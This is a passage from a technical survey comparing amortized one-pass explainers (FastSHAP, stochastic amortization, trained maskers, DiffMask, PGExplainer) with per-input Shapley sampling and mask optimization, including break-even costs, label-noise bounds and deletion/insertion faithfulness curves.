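In theory, correcting the sum at the end should be enough, because without the constraint, the scores that minimize this loss differ from the Shapley values by the same amount on every feature, just as the earlier scores (0.49, 0.29, −0.06) are each 0.06 too low. Correcting during training therefore probably helps by making optimization easier. Jethani and colleagues also tried penalizing incorrect sums, but this increased the distance in every configuration they tested.

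The matching budgets come from a comparison of FastSHAP with four samplers on datasets of news articles (60 features), census incomes (12) and company bankruptcies (96). The reference was KernelSHAP run to convergence.

| Sampler | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Antithetic permutation sampling | 200–500 |

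On a fourth dataset, about bank marketing, the budgets ranged from 200 to nearly 1,000 under three different value functions, so the speed advantage doesn't depend on one way of removing features.

These budgets correspond to less accuracy than their size suggests. One ordering of the 96 bankruptcy features takes 97 evaluations, so even 500 evaluations cover only about five orderings. The census data has 12 features, so computing exact Shapley values would take 4,096 evaluations, only about twice the largest budget in the table. Jethani and colleagues describe FastSHAP as at least 200 times faster than the best sampler, but this figure counts one pass through the explainer as one model evaluation and leaves out training.

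### When training pays for itself

A one-pass explainer must be trained first, so it saves time overall only if it explains more than T / (c − e) inputs, where T is the extra training time, c is the sampler's time per input and e is the explainer's time per input.

The earlier break-even figures for FastSHAP, about 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and 135 Imagenette images, are based on the assumption that its training time covers everything it needs, including the surrogate model that must be trained first. Jethani and colleagues describe their training times as covering "the surrogate and/or explainer models". This suggests that FastSHAP's 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 include both, but they do not say so explicitly.

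The timings for KernelSHAP with the surrogate help separate surrogate training time from explainer training time. KernelSHAP has no explainer to train, so its training times, 362 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 73 on Imagenette, must be for the surrogate alone. Explaining 1,000 images took 460 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 586 on Imagenette. The table gives the break-even number of images under each reading of FastSHAP's training time.

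| Compared with | FastSHAP's time includes the surrogate? | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, removed regions set to zero | Yes | 1,530 | 135 |
| KernelSHAP, removed regions set to zero | No | 2,330 | 200 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | Yes | 720 | 125 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | No | 1,510 | 250 |

The comparison with the surrogate is fairer because both methods then need the surrogate and use the same value function. On the more likely reading, FastSHAP breaks even after about 720 images on CIFAR-10 and 125 on Imagenette.

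The break-even point also depends on how many samples KernelSHAP uses, since its running time is roughly proportional to that number. The figure of 720 images is based on timings with the default 2,440 samples. It would fall to about 18 if KernelSHAP needed 100,000 samples per image, as it did for the vision transformers mentioned earlier, and rise to about 3,500 if 500 samples were enough. The most informative comparison uses the number of samples at which both methods are equally accurate. Jethani and colleagues did not have that number for images because they considered true Shapley values infeasible to compute there, so they relied on inclusion and exclusion scores instead.

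### Learning from noisy explanations

The other way to train a one-pass explainer is to fit it to explanations from a sampler. Accurate training labels are expensive, but in *Stochastic Amortization* Covert and colleagues show that they needn't be accurate. Four quantities matter:

- **L:** the network's average squared error against the exact explanations.
- **L̃:** its average squared error against noisy labels from the sampler.
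- **N:** the noise, or the labels' average squared distance from their own expected value.
- **B:** the bias, or the average squared distance between the labels' expected value and the exact explanation.

They are related by

(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)².

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. For a fixed network and fresh labels, random label errors add N to the loss regardless of the network's output. The remainder, L̃ − N, is the squared distance from the network's output to the expected label, and B is the squared distance from the expected label to the exact explanation. The distance from the network's output to the exact explanation therefore lies between the absolute difference and the sum of √(L̃ − N) and √B.

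If the labels in the three-feature game come from single random orderings, then N = 0.045 and B = 0, so a network with a loss of 0.049 on fresh labels has a true squared error of 0.004. If the sampler instead had a bias of B = 0.010, the same loss would be consistent with any true error between about 0.0014 and 0.0266. With this bias, even a network that learned the expected labels perfectly would still have a true error of 0.010.

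Label noise averages out with more training data, but it slows training. Covert and colleagues prove an error bound for a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent. The bound grows with the noise and shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps. They warn that extremely noisy labels could in principle prevent a network from learning.

The image experiments used Imagenette photographs divided into 196 patches. KernelSHAP produced the noisiest training labels with 512 samples per image and the references with a million. The trained network was much more accurate than its labels. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the labels used roughly a tenth as many or fewer. Under the 5% rule, a matching budget of 40,000 samples requires a reference with at least 800,000, so a million was enough.

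That comparison leaves out the computation needed to make labels and train the network. Covert and colleagues also ran a test with equal computation per image, in which KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples and the network's labels used 2,257, with the difference going to training. The network had lower error at every dataset size tested, from 250 images to 10,000. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP at equal computation, so having an unbiased training signal seems to matter more than where the signal comes from.

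The bound also explains why the biased SGD-Shapley labels mentioned earlier gave poor results. An evaluator who used the same biased sampler to compute the reference could easily miss this failure, because the network's output would closely match that reference.

### Why one pass can beat its teacher

A network can be more accurate than the sampled explanations it learned from. The sampler computes each input's explanation from scratch, while the network fits many inputs with one set of weights. Because similar inputs tend to have similar explanations, random errors in their training labels partly cancel.

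In a simple case, 30 inputs all have the Shapley values of the three-feature game, and each is labeled using one random ordering. Each label has an expected squared error of 0.045. A network that has to give all 30 inputs the same output does best by outputting the average label, which has an expected squared error of 0.045/30 = 0.0015. Sampling each input separately would take 30 orderings per input to reach the same error, while the network was trained on one per input.

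Real inputs differ, and averaging over them blurs those differences. If this blurring added 0.003 to the squared error, the total would be 0.0045, and the network would be as accurate as sampling 10 orderings. The advantage would also disappear with better labels. With 20 orderings per input, each label would have a squared error of 0.00225, less than the 0.003 from blurring alone.

If this account is right, the benefit should grow with the number of training inputs. Covert and colleagues found this on a related problem, scoring how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. With 50 samples per example, amortization helped only a little on 250 examples and much more as the dataset approached 10,000. A network with enough capacity to memorize its labels would lose the advantage, since it would reproduce the labels' errors.

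A one-pass explainer can be more accurate than a sampler that uses the same amount of computation. But the explainer's error on a given input is fixed once training ends, while the sampler's error keeps falling as it takes more samples, so the sampler always becomes more accurate eventually.

### Results for text and time series

Text is harder because inputs vary in length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* restates experiments that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 on Yelp reviews and MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They found that the rankings from sampling methods change with the random seed, especially for longer texts. Their one-pass explainer learned efficiently even from a tenth of the training data. In a test that removes the top-ranked words, it was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and less faithful than slower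 methods.

The reference for their learning curves was a permutation sampler called SVS-25, named for its 25 samples. Its rankings still contain some noise, so even exact Shapley values would not correlate perfectly with them. The measured correlations therefore probably understate the network's accuracy.

*GRAIL* compares a learned explainer with its per-input method on time series, including electrocardiogram (ECG) heartbeats. Both score named regions of the signal. The per-input method, which the paper calls exact, is the 128-ordering sampler described above. It estimates Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for grouped features.

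The comparison uses a faithfulness score instead of a distance. The score is the correlation between a region's importance and the change in the model's output when a generator replaces that region with another plausible one. A higher score is better.

| Data | Per-input method | Learned explainer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Synthetic signals with static features | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.227 |
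| ECG heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.052 |
| LUDB (ECGs with age and sex) | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.124 |

The learned explainer took 9 to 35 milliseconds per signal, compared with 2.7 to 12.5 seconds for the per-input method. The difference on LUDB isn't statistically significant, but with only 20 examples the test could easily have missed a real one. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.556 against 0.872 for ECG heartbeats, but the appendix gives those values for synthetic signals, so the ECG result needs some caution.

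This explainer is also not purely one-pass, because before its forward pass it hides parts of the signal in turn and records how the model's output changes. An earlier version without this step was three to five times faster, but its faithfulness on synthetic signals was about −0.18, worse than expected from random scores. The paper suggests that those signals have too little stable structure for a single pass to learn. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the later version scored 0.556 on the same kind of data. The two versions also differ in architecture and training targets, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra model queries.

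### Whether the reference is itself faithful

A small distance to a converged reference shows that the network accurately approximates the Shapley values defined by the chosen value function. Sampling more subsets doesn't test whether that value function was a good choice. In the bank marketing experiment, FastSHAP came close to the reference under all three value functions, so an evaluator can't use closeness to choose among them.

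A model may have two identical input columns but use only the first. If its output rises by 1 from the empty input to the full input, the Shapley values under the marginal rule are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, either column is enough to infer the other, so v is 1 when at least one is present, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). A one-pass explainer trained under the conditional rule could therefore have zero distance to its reference and still give half the credit to a column the model never uses.

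Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Listing both columns may suit someone who wants to know which columns carry the relevant information, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model's output depends on. A longer sampling run would only bring the scores closer to (0.5, 0.5).

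## Comparison with masks optimized for each input

With an unbiased sampler, more computation brings a Shapley estimate closer to a single correct answer. For masks, a longer search lowers the objective, but the mask with the lowest objective may explain the model less faithfully than one that a network outputs in a single pass. A gap between these two masks is therefore harder to interpret than a gap between Shapley estimates.

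### Optimizing a mask for one image

The mask search described earlier looks for a small region to delete. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also propose a preservation version, which looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the prediction. Let f_c be the classifier's score for class c, and let the mask m give each pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The quantities to minimize are

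deletion: f_c(x masked by m) + λ · Σ (1 − m)

preservation: −f_c(x masked by m) + λ · Σ m

where the sums run over all pixels. To remove a pixel, Fong and Vedaldi replace it with a constant color, noise or a strong blur.

Without further restrictions, the search tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the classifier. In one of their examples, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp artifacts to the sky, after which the classifier no longer recognized the image. They made such masks harder to find by using a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalizing roughness and shifting the image at random. The deletion search then works as follows:

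1. Start with the smallest circular mask at the center of the image that suppresses the class score by 99%.
2. Enlarge the mask smoothly to the size of the image, shift the image by a few pixels, and blur it wherever the mask is low.
3. Run the classifier, then add 10⁻⁴ times the amount removed and 10⁻² times the mask's roughness to the class score.
4. Use the gradient of this total to adjust the mask.
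5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mask has had 300 updates.

The total in step 3 combines a score, an area and a roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore fixes the area in advance and maximizes f_c(x masked by m) over smooth masks that keep a given fraction of the image.

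To hold the mask to a target area, they sort its values and heavily penalize any difference from the sorted values of a mask with exactly that area. For ten pixels and a target area of 20%, those values are eight zeros followed by two ones. They ran 1,600 optimization steps for each of six areas between 5% and 80%, or 9,600 steps per image. The final mask is the smallest one that scores at least as high as the original image.

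In the porcupine example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. The rest of the photograph may contain real evidence against "porcupine". But the objective also lets the search go past the model's original output, so a very high score is not evidence that the mask is very faithful.

### Training a network on a mask objective

A one-pass masker minimizes a similar total, averaged over many images. The loss that Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use for one image and class is

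λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · area − log f_c(kept part) + λ₃ · f_c(removed part)^λ₄

where f_c is now a probability and area is the mask's average value. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they set λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. The small exponent λ₄ maintains the pressure to remove evidence even at low probabilities. A remaining probability of 0.01 still adds 5 × 0.01^0.3, or about 1.26, to the loss.

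Dabkowski and Gal trained the masker on 250,000 images. The masker takes both an image and a class as input, but under naive training it ignored the class and always masked the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and penalizing any mask it produced in those cases. They also chose the replacement at random, either a blur or a noisy color, so the masker couldn't adapt to either. The trained network produces more than 100 masks per second.

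To grade a mask, they crop the original image to the tightest rectangle around the salient region, resize the crop and run the classifier on it. If the crop covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability p, the saliency metric is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where lower is better.

A crop covering 10% of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −2.08. The crop contains ordinary pixels, so a mask gains nothing from adversarial patterns. But the metric is sensitive to stray pixels. If one pixel in a corner stretched the rectangle to 60% of the image and the probability rose to 0.9, the score would worsen to −0.41.

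On the GoogLeNet classifier, the masker scored 0.318, compared with 0.451 for a simple gradient method and 0.284 for boxes drawn by people. Dabkowski and Gal did not report this metric for per-input masks. They compared the two approaches only on locating objects, where the error rate was 36.9% for the masker and 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

That difference is weak evidence about amortization, because Fong and Vedaldi's masks were optimized with only a deletion objective. It is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because the test compares masks with human-drawn boxes. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that recognizes polar bears by the snow around them. A faithful mask for that classifier would highlight the snow, and the test would count it as an error.

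### When a lower objective gives a worse explanation

Dabkowski and Gal attribute the weakness of per-input masks to overfitting. They argue that a search on one image can find a mask that changes the output for reasons peculiar to that image, while a network that must mask many images has to rely on patterns that recur. They concede that a network could in theory learn adversarial masks too, but consider this hard in practice.

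The artifacts in the sky support the first premise. Masks can also mislead without artifacts. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The model is almost always right, so it must be counting both digits. Yet an exact search for the smallest sufficient input always returns a single digit, because the model also outputs "yes" for one 8 on its own.

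Suppose the sequence is 8, 3, 8, 1, 8 and each kept digit adds 0.1 to the objective. The best mask keeps one 8 and has an objective of 0.1. A mask that keeps all three 8s and the 1 preserves the same answer, but its objective is 0.4. Its amortization gap is therefore 0.3, even though only this mask shows which digits the model counted.

De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. The model may have used an input even if that input can be dropped. They also found this in question answering. For a question about where a football team practiced, exact search kept little besides the answer and discarded the question. A smoother mask or a better optimizer would not help, since these masks are already optimal. They correctly identify a sufficient part of the input, but not necessarily the parts the model used.

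### What a shared network does and does not prevent

Recurring patterns can be just as misleading. If a one-pass masker could infer the model's answer, it could learn to keep one copy of the more frequent digit in every sequence. This rule would preserve the model's answer across the whole dataset but hide the fact that the model counts digits.

DiffMask, the one-pass method from De Cao and colleagues, avoids this hindsight bias by limiting what the masker receives. Small networks read the model's internal states up to a chosen layer and predict which inputs the model doesn't need. In the counting task, the model compares each digit with the question in the first layer and counts only in later layers. A masker that reads only the first layer can identify a 3 as irrelevant, but not which 8s will be redundant, so it keeps every 8 and every 1. The protection comes at least partly from this restriction,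 and a shared network without it could have the same bias.

De Cao and colleagues also optimized DiffMask without amortization, on a single sentence for a sentiment classifier. The resulting mask removed every internal state at every layer. This was possible because DiffMask learns the vector that replaces removed states, and a vector fitted to one sentence can produce that sentence's prediction by itself. When they also stopped learning the vector, they found no meaningful pattern. The ablation therefore shows that learning the replacement from one input is risky, but it is weaker evidence about per-input masks with a fixed replacement.

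Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, cast more doubt on the second premise. They warn that even a shared masker can learn adversarial masks when trained against one fixed classifier. To counter this, they followed earlier work by continuing to train the classifier on masked images and drawing from a pool of its past versions. In a matched comparison, this lowered the localization error from 35.7% to 33.4%.

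But the resulting masks show what any classifier could use. Phang and colleagues say the masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Someone measuring faithfulness should therefore use the version trained against the fixed classifier, even though it locates objects less well.

They also found that a masker with two convolutional layers needs little data. When it trained on ten images from each of 1,000 classes, its error was 38.5%, only 0.7 points higher than when it trained on the whole set with the same limit on training steps. It did better than a masker trained on 125 images from each of 100 classes, even though that masker had more images in total. This suggests that finding objects depends on patterns that recur across images, and that the variety of training images matters more than their number. The result provides little information about evidence that occurs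 in only a few images.

Evidence that a classifier uses on only a few inputs is the main reason to doubt that sharing a masking network across inputs helps. A bird classifier might rely on the beak in 99% of photographs and on a leg ring in the rest. A network that always highlights the beak would miss the ring, but those photographs would barely raise its average loss, so training would do little to fix the error. A mask optimized for a single ring photograph is not influenced by the other photographs, so it could highlight the ring.

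### Direct comparisons from 2020

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest comparison under one objective. Its mask replaces part of the signal inside an image classifier with noise. Both versions of the method minimize the classification loss plus a penalty on the information that gets through. The Per-Sample version optimizes the mask separately for each image in ten steps, using ten noisy copies at each step. The Readout version trains a small network to predict the mask from the classifier's internal features.

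Schulz and colleagues ranked square tiles of each image by importance and removed them from the most important to the least, then in the reverse order. The score is the area between the two curves of the classifier's output, and higher is better. The table shows their results on the ImageNet validation set with the same penalty weight for both versions.

| Classifier and tile size | Per-Sample | Readout (one-pass) | Difference |
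|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-50, 14 × 14 pixels | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.035 |
| VGG-16, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.092 |
| VGG-16, 14 × 14 pixels | 0.585 | 0.536 | 0.049 |

The per-input masks did better in all four comparisons, which goes against the overfitting argument. Smoothing probably helped. Without it, the Per-Sample masks overfitted to a grid, because some layers of the classifier skip parts of their input. Restricting the set of masks may therefore matter more for a per-input search than using a shared network.

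The size of Per-Sample's advantage is less certain. Schulz and colleagues tuned their settings on this same score and trained the Readout network only with the penalty weight that had worked best for Per-Sample. The per-input search also had the target class in its loss, whereas the Readout network had to infer the class from the features. The Readout network has only three layers, each processing one location at a time, so a larger network might have narrowed the gap.

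The counting task gives the opposite result. De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores for the model's internal states with the known answer, which spreads importance evenly over the digits that the model counts. The average divergence from this answer, where zero is perfect, was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.18 for Schulz and colleagues' per-input method and 0.27 for exact search. But these methods differ in more than amortization, and the task has the redundancy that causes hindsight bias. The results are also from 2020 and involve older models, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to current ones.

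### Graph models with known answers

A more recent test uses models whose workings are known exactly. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand so that each detects one chemical motif (a small arrangement of atoms) in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, so if an explainer ranks an atom outside the motif above one inside it, the error comes from the explainer.

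The benchmark includes GNNExplainer, which optimizes a mask for each molecule, and PGExplainer, which trains a network to predict one. On most motifs, neither did better than chance. Shapley sampling did much better, and with 100 samples it ranked the atoms perfectly in at least 85% of the tested molecules for nine of the 14 motifs. Its worst result was on a large motif, where it ranked the atoms perfectly in three of 22 molecules. More samples improved its results.

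Extra tuning did not make the mask methods reliable. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 random settings of GNNExplainer on a single molecule with a simple motif, and none gave a correct explanation. They also ran PGExplainer seven times for the same motif with its best settings, and it converged once.

PGExplainer is also limited by its inputs. It scores each chemical bond from the model's final-layer states for the two atoms that the bond joins, and in these models most of those states are zero. Bonds inside and outside the motif can therefore have identical inputs, and more training would not help PGExplainer distinguish them. Other one-pass explainers would not necessarily have this problem.

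PGExplainer worked reasonably well on only one motif, and even there it mishandled rare evidence. The model detects a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen, and a single bond to another atom. In most training molecules, a carbon with the double bond also has the single bond, so PGExplainer learned to check only for the double bond. It therefore wrongly highlights formyl anions, rare groups that have the double bond but not the single bond. Under one of the two output rules tested, GNNExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule with this motif.

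Such errors barely affect averages. In the 140,000 test cases without the relevant motif, PGExplainer failed only once, on a molecule with a formyl anion. Its success on the others is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explainer that gives every atom the same score also passes that test.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a leaderboard, because hand-built models may behave differently from trained ones. The order of the methods changed when they built a detector with a more common architecture. On that detector, the average chance of ranking a motif atom above another atom was 0.71 for GNNExplainer, 0.65 for Shapley sampling and 0.50 for PGExplainer. The benchmark shows that both kinds of mask explainer can fail, but not which kind fails more often in practice.

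### Controls for a fair comparison

A single run of a mask optimizer is a poor reference. De Cao and colleagues compared per-sentence masks with exact search on sentences of up to 25 words. Their optimizer found an optimal mask for only 33% of the sentences, and an alternative did for 9%. An evaluator should run the search several times from different starting masks and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Choosing the run with the best faithfulness score instead would favor the per-input method, because the one-pass explainer gets only one attempt.

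The evaluator should also check whether the restarts agree, for example by dividing the area that two masks share by the area covered by at least one of them. In the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, three different one-digit masks are equally good, so two random restarts would agree only a third of the time. Disagreement at the same objective value means the objective doesn't determine the explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every restart might find the same misleading mask. In the football example, every restart could keep the answer and drop the question.

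One of the restarts should begin from the one-pass mask, and any improvement from there is part of the amortization gap. The evaluator can judge what that improvement is worth by also recording a separate faithfulness score during the search. If both the objective and the separate score improve, the network has probably missed something real, but if the objective improves while the separate score gets worse, the search is probably overfitting. The separate score should use a different feature-removal method from the objective, or it may reward the same artifacts.

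The one-pass mask and the per-input mask should keep the same share of the image. If a one-pass mask keeps 20% of an image and preserves a class probability of 0.90, while a per-input mask keeps 8% and preserves 0.85, either could be better at a matched size. To match sizes, the evaluator can keep the 10% of the image's pixels that the one-pass mask scores highest and run the fixed-area search for the per-input mask at 10%. The evaluator can then apply the same smoothing to both masks and repeat the comparison at other sizes.

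The last control is a test model with planted evidence. The evaluator can set the weights by hand, or train a classifier on images in which a small colored square determines the class. A trained classifier might use something else, so the evaluator should confirm that its output changes when the square changes. To test whether a masker misses rare evidence, the evaluator should add a second cue that decides the class in about 1% of images, and report those images separately. Otherwise, a masker could score 99% while failing on all of them. Some images should also contain two copies of the same cue, because a search for the smallest sufficient mask will tend to keep only one, even if the model uses both.

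## Deletion and insertion curves

Comparing two masks at one size requires choosing that size. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this choice by testing an explanation's ranking at every size. Researchers often use them to score the faithfulness of saliency maps.

### How the curves work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two tests because they wanted a score that didn't depend on human judgment, as tests based on human-drawn boxes do. Their procedure is:

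1. Rank the pixels by their scores, from most to least important.
2. For deletion, start with the full image and remove the next N pixels in the ranking. For insertion, start with a heavily blurred image and restore the next N.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels are left to remove or restore.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels changed, and take the area under the curve.

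A good explanation has a small area under the deletion curve, because removing the pixels it ranks highest quickly lowers the model's score for the predicted class. It also has a large area under the insertion curve, because restoring those pixels quickly raises the score.

RISE is a per-input explainer that averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image. With 8,000 masks per image on the ResNet-50 classifier, its deletion area was 0.108 and its insertion area 0.727. LIME, another per-input method, scored 0.122 and 0.694. Across three RISE runs, the averages had a standard deviation below 0.001. Differences of 0.01 to 0.03 can therefore separate established methods, which gives a rough scale for judging how much faithfulness is lost to amortization.

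### The areas in the three-feature game

In the three-feature game, the Shapley values rank the features 1, 2, 3. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The area under the insertion curve is the average height of its three segments, (0.2 + 0.65 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.583.

| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion area | Deletion curve | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
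| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.583 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.217 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.517 | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.283 |

The one-pass output (0.45, 0.40, 0.05) ranks the features correctly, so its curve cost is zero on both tests, although all three values are wrong. A single sampled permutation has an even chance of giving feature 2 more credit than feature 1. The resulting ranking, 2, 1, 3, has a curve cost of 0.067 on each test. The average curve cost is therefore 0.033 with one permutation and about 0.008 with three, which have a 1 in 8 chance of producing the wrong ranking. An evaluator comparing the one-pass explainer with this sampler would find that amortization improved faithfulness if the sampler used few permutations, and that the two tied if it used enough.

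If both tests remove features in the same way, the deletion curve for a ranking is the insertion curve for the reversed ranking, read backward. For example, the deletion area for the ranking 1, 2, 3 equals the insertion area for 3, 2, 1. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state a simpler identity, in which the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area. But in their formula for deletion, the least important features are removed first. The identity doesn't hold for the procedure above, so an evaluator needs both areas.

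### Choices that change the result

The step size determines which ranking errors affect the curve. If the evaluator adds two features at a time in the three-feature game, the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 both have an insertion area of 0.60, so the area doesn't reveal the sampler's mistake. The averaging rule also matters when there are few features. The insertion curve for 1, 2, 3 has an area of 0.583 by the trapezoidal rule, but the plain average of its four points is 0.55, and leaving out the empty input raises the average to 0.733. With 196 regions, these differences would be small.

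Stopping a deletion test early can reverse the comparison. In an earlier example, the model outputs 0.6 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.2 if feature 3 is present. The one-pass explainer wrongly ranked feature 3 first, yet scored better when the test removed only the top feature. Over the whole deletion curve, where a lower area is better, it scores worse than the Shapley ranking (0.533 against 0.467), because removing both features 1 and 2 early lowers the output more.

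Region size affects the two tests in opposite ways. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested its own method on 1,000 ImageNet images, varying the grid on which it scores each image. Finer grids gave sharper maps and better deletion scores. Coarser grids gave better insertion scores because their maps were more spread out, which restores secondary evidence from several parts of the image early on. To compare a one-pass network that outputs a 14 × 14 grid with a per-input method that scores single pixels, the evaluator should therefore first average the pixel scores within the same 196 regions.

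The curve also depends on which output is recorded. Accuracy changes only when another class becomes the most probable, so in a two-class problem it stays the same when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead track entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. In a two-class problem, entropy is the same at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.1, so a removal that reversed the prediction from one to the other would return their curve to its starting value.

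The evaluator should track the probability of the predicted class, not the true class. Suppose a classifier given a photograph of a cat assigns a probability of 0.90 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat". The area under a deletion curve for "cat" will probably be small for almost any ranking, because the curve starts at 0.05. The explanation would seem faithful even though the test didn't measure what the "dog" prediction depends on.

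Raw areas are also hard to compare across images, because the best possible area varies. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows this with synthetic images in which the model's output should rise in a straight line as the relevant pixels return and then stay at 1. If a fraction q of the pixels is relevant, the best insertion area is 1 − q/2 and the best deletion area is q/2. An insertion area of 0.90 is therefore the best possible when q is 20%, but when q is 5% the best is 0.975.

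Subtracting two explanations' areas on the same image cancels this difference in the best possible score. Some evaluators also rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting v(none) and dividing by v(all) − v(none). In the three-feature game, this raises the penalty for the wrong ranking from 0.067 to 0.074. If the model's output barely differs between the full and empty inputs, the divisor is close to zero, so one such image can dominate the average. Reporting the unscaled difference as well would reveal this.

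### FastSHAP's results on images

Jethani and colleagues' exclusion and inclusion scores for FastSHAP are versions of these two areas, computed on 1,000 images. They measure how often a separately trained evaluator model agreed with the original classifier. The table gives the areas used in the earlier comparison with KernelSHAP under the same surrogate model, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A positive cost means that FastSHAP did worse.

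| Test | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exclusion (lower is better) | 0.42 (0.41–0.43) | 0.54 (0.52–0.55) | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, inclusion (higher is better) | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) | 0.08 |
| Imagenette, exclusion (lower is better) | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) | 0.61 (0.60–0.62) | −0.10 |
| Imagenette, inclusion (higher is better) | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.03 |

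Whether amortization reduces faithfulness depends on the test. On both datasets, FastSHAP, the amortized method, is better at finding regions whose removal changes the prediction, while KernelSHAP, the per-instance method, is better at finding regions that are enough to restore it. Jethani and colleagues were surprised that KernelSHAP did so well on the second test, since its maps looked noisy.

The noise may be the reason. A noisy map scatters its top-ranked regions over the image. A classifier can often recognize an object from scattered patches, which helps inclusion, but it can also do so when scattered patches are missing, which hurts exclusion. FastSHAP's maps concentrate on the object, so removing their top regions takes away most of the evidence. This would match the effect of sharp and spread-out maps in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but Jethani and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

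If so, FastSHAP's lead on exclusion would shrink if KernelSHAP ran with more than its default budget. The effect on inclusion is harder to predict, because less noise would make the ranking more accurate but might also make it less scattered. An evaluator could test this by plotting the areas under both curves for KernelSHAP at increasing budgets until the areas stop changing. The table shows the loss of faithfulness relative to KernelSHAP at its default budget, which may differ in size and even in sign from the loss relative to converged Shapley values.

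A method can also get a good area without accurate Shapley values. GradCAM, a gradient-based method that doesn't estimate them, had an exclusion area of 0.52 on Imagenette, almost the same as FastSHAP's 0.51. When Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on only a quarter of the Imagenette data, it still beat most of the other methods on both tests. Either FastSHAP needs little training data, or errors in its scores have little effect on the areas.

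Jethani and colleagues repeated the tests with log-odds instead of accuracy and found a similar ordering of methods, so the choice of output is less likely to explain the result.

### Exact Shapley values can have a worse curve

The insertion curve counts a feature's contribution only when it is added to the features ranked above it, while a Shapley value also counts its contribution when added to other sets of features, so the two can favor different rankings.

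*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a counterexample with three features. On their own, features 1, 2 and 3 add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, but features 1 and 2 together change it by a further A. The Shapley values split A equally between features 1 and 2, giving 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. If A is −1.5, the values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so feature 2 ranks above feature 3. But once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only 0.5, while feature 3 adds 1. Inserting the features in Shapley order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11, while the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5.

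Redundant features have the same effect. In the example where feature 1 or feature 2 is enough for an output of 0.6, the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

The best ranking for insertion puts one of the redundant features first and feature 3 second, while the best ranking for deletion puts both redundant features first. No single ranking is best on both tests, so even a perfect explainer will score below the best possible result on at least one of them.

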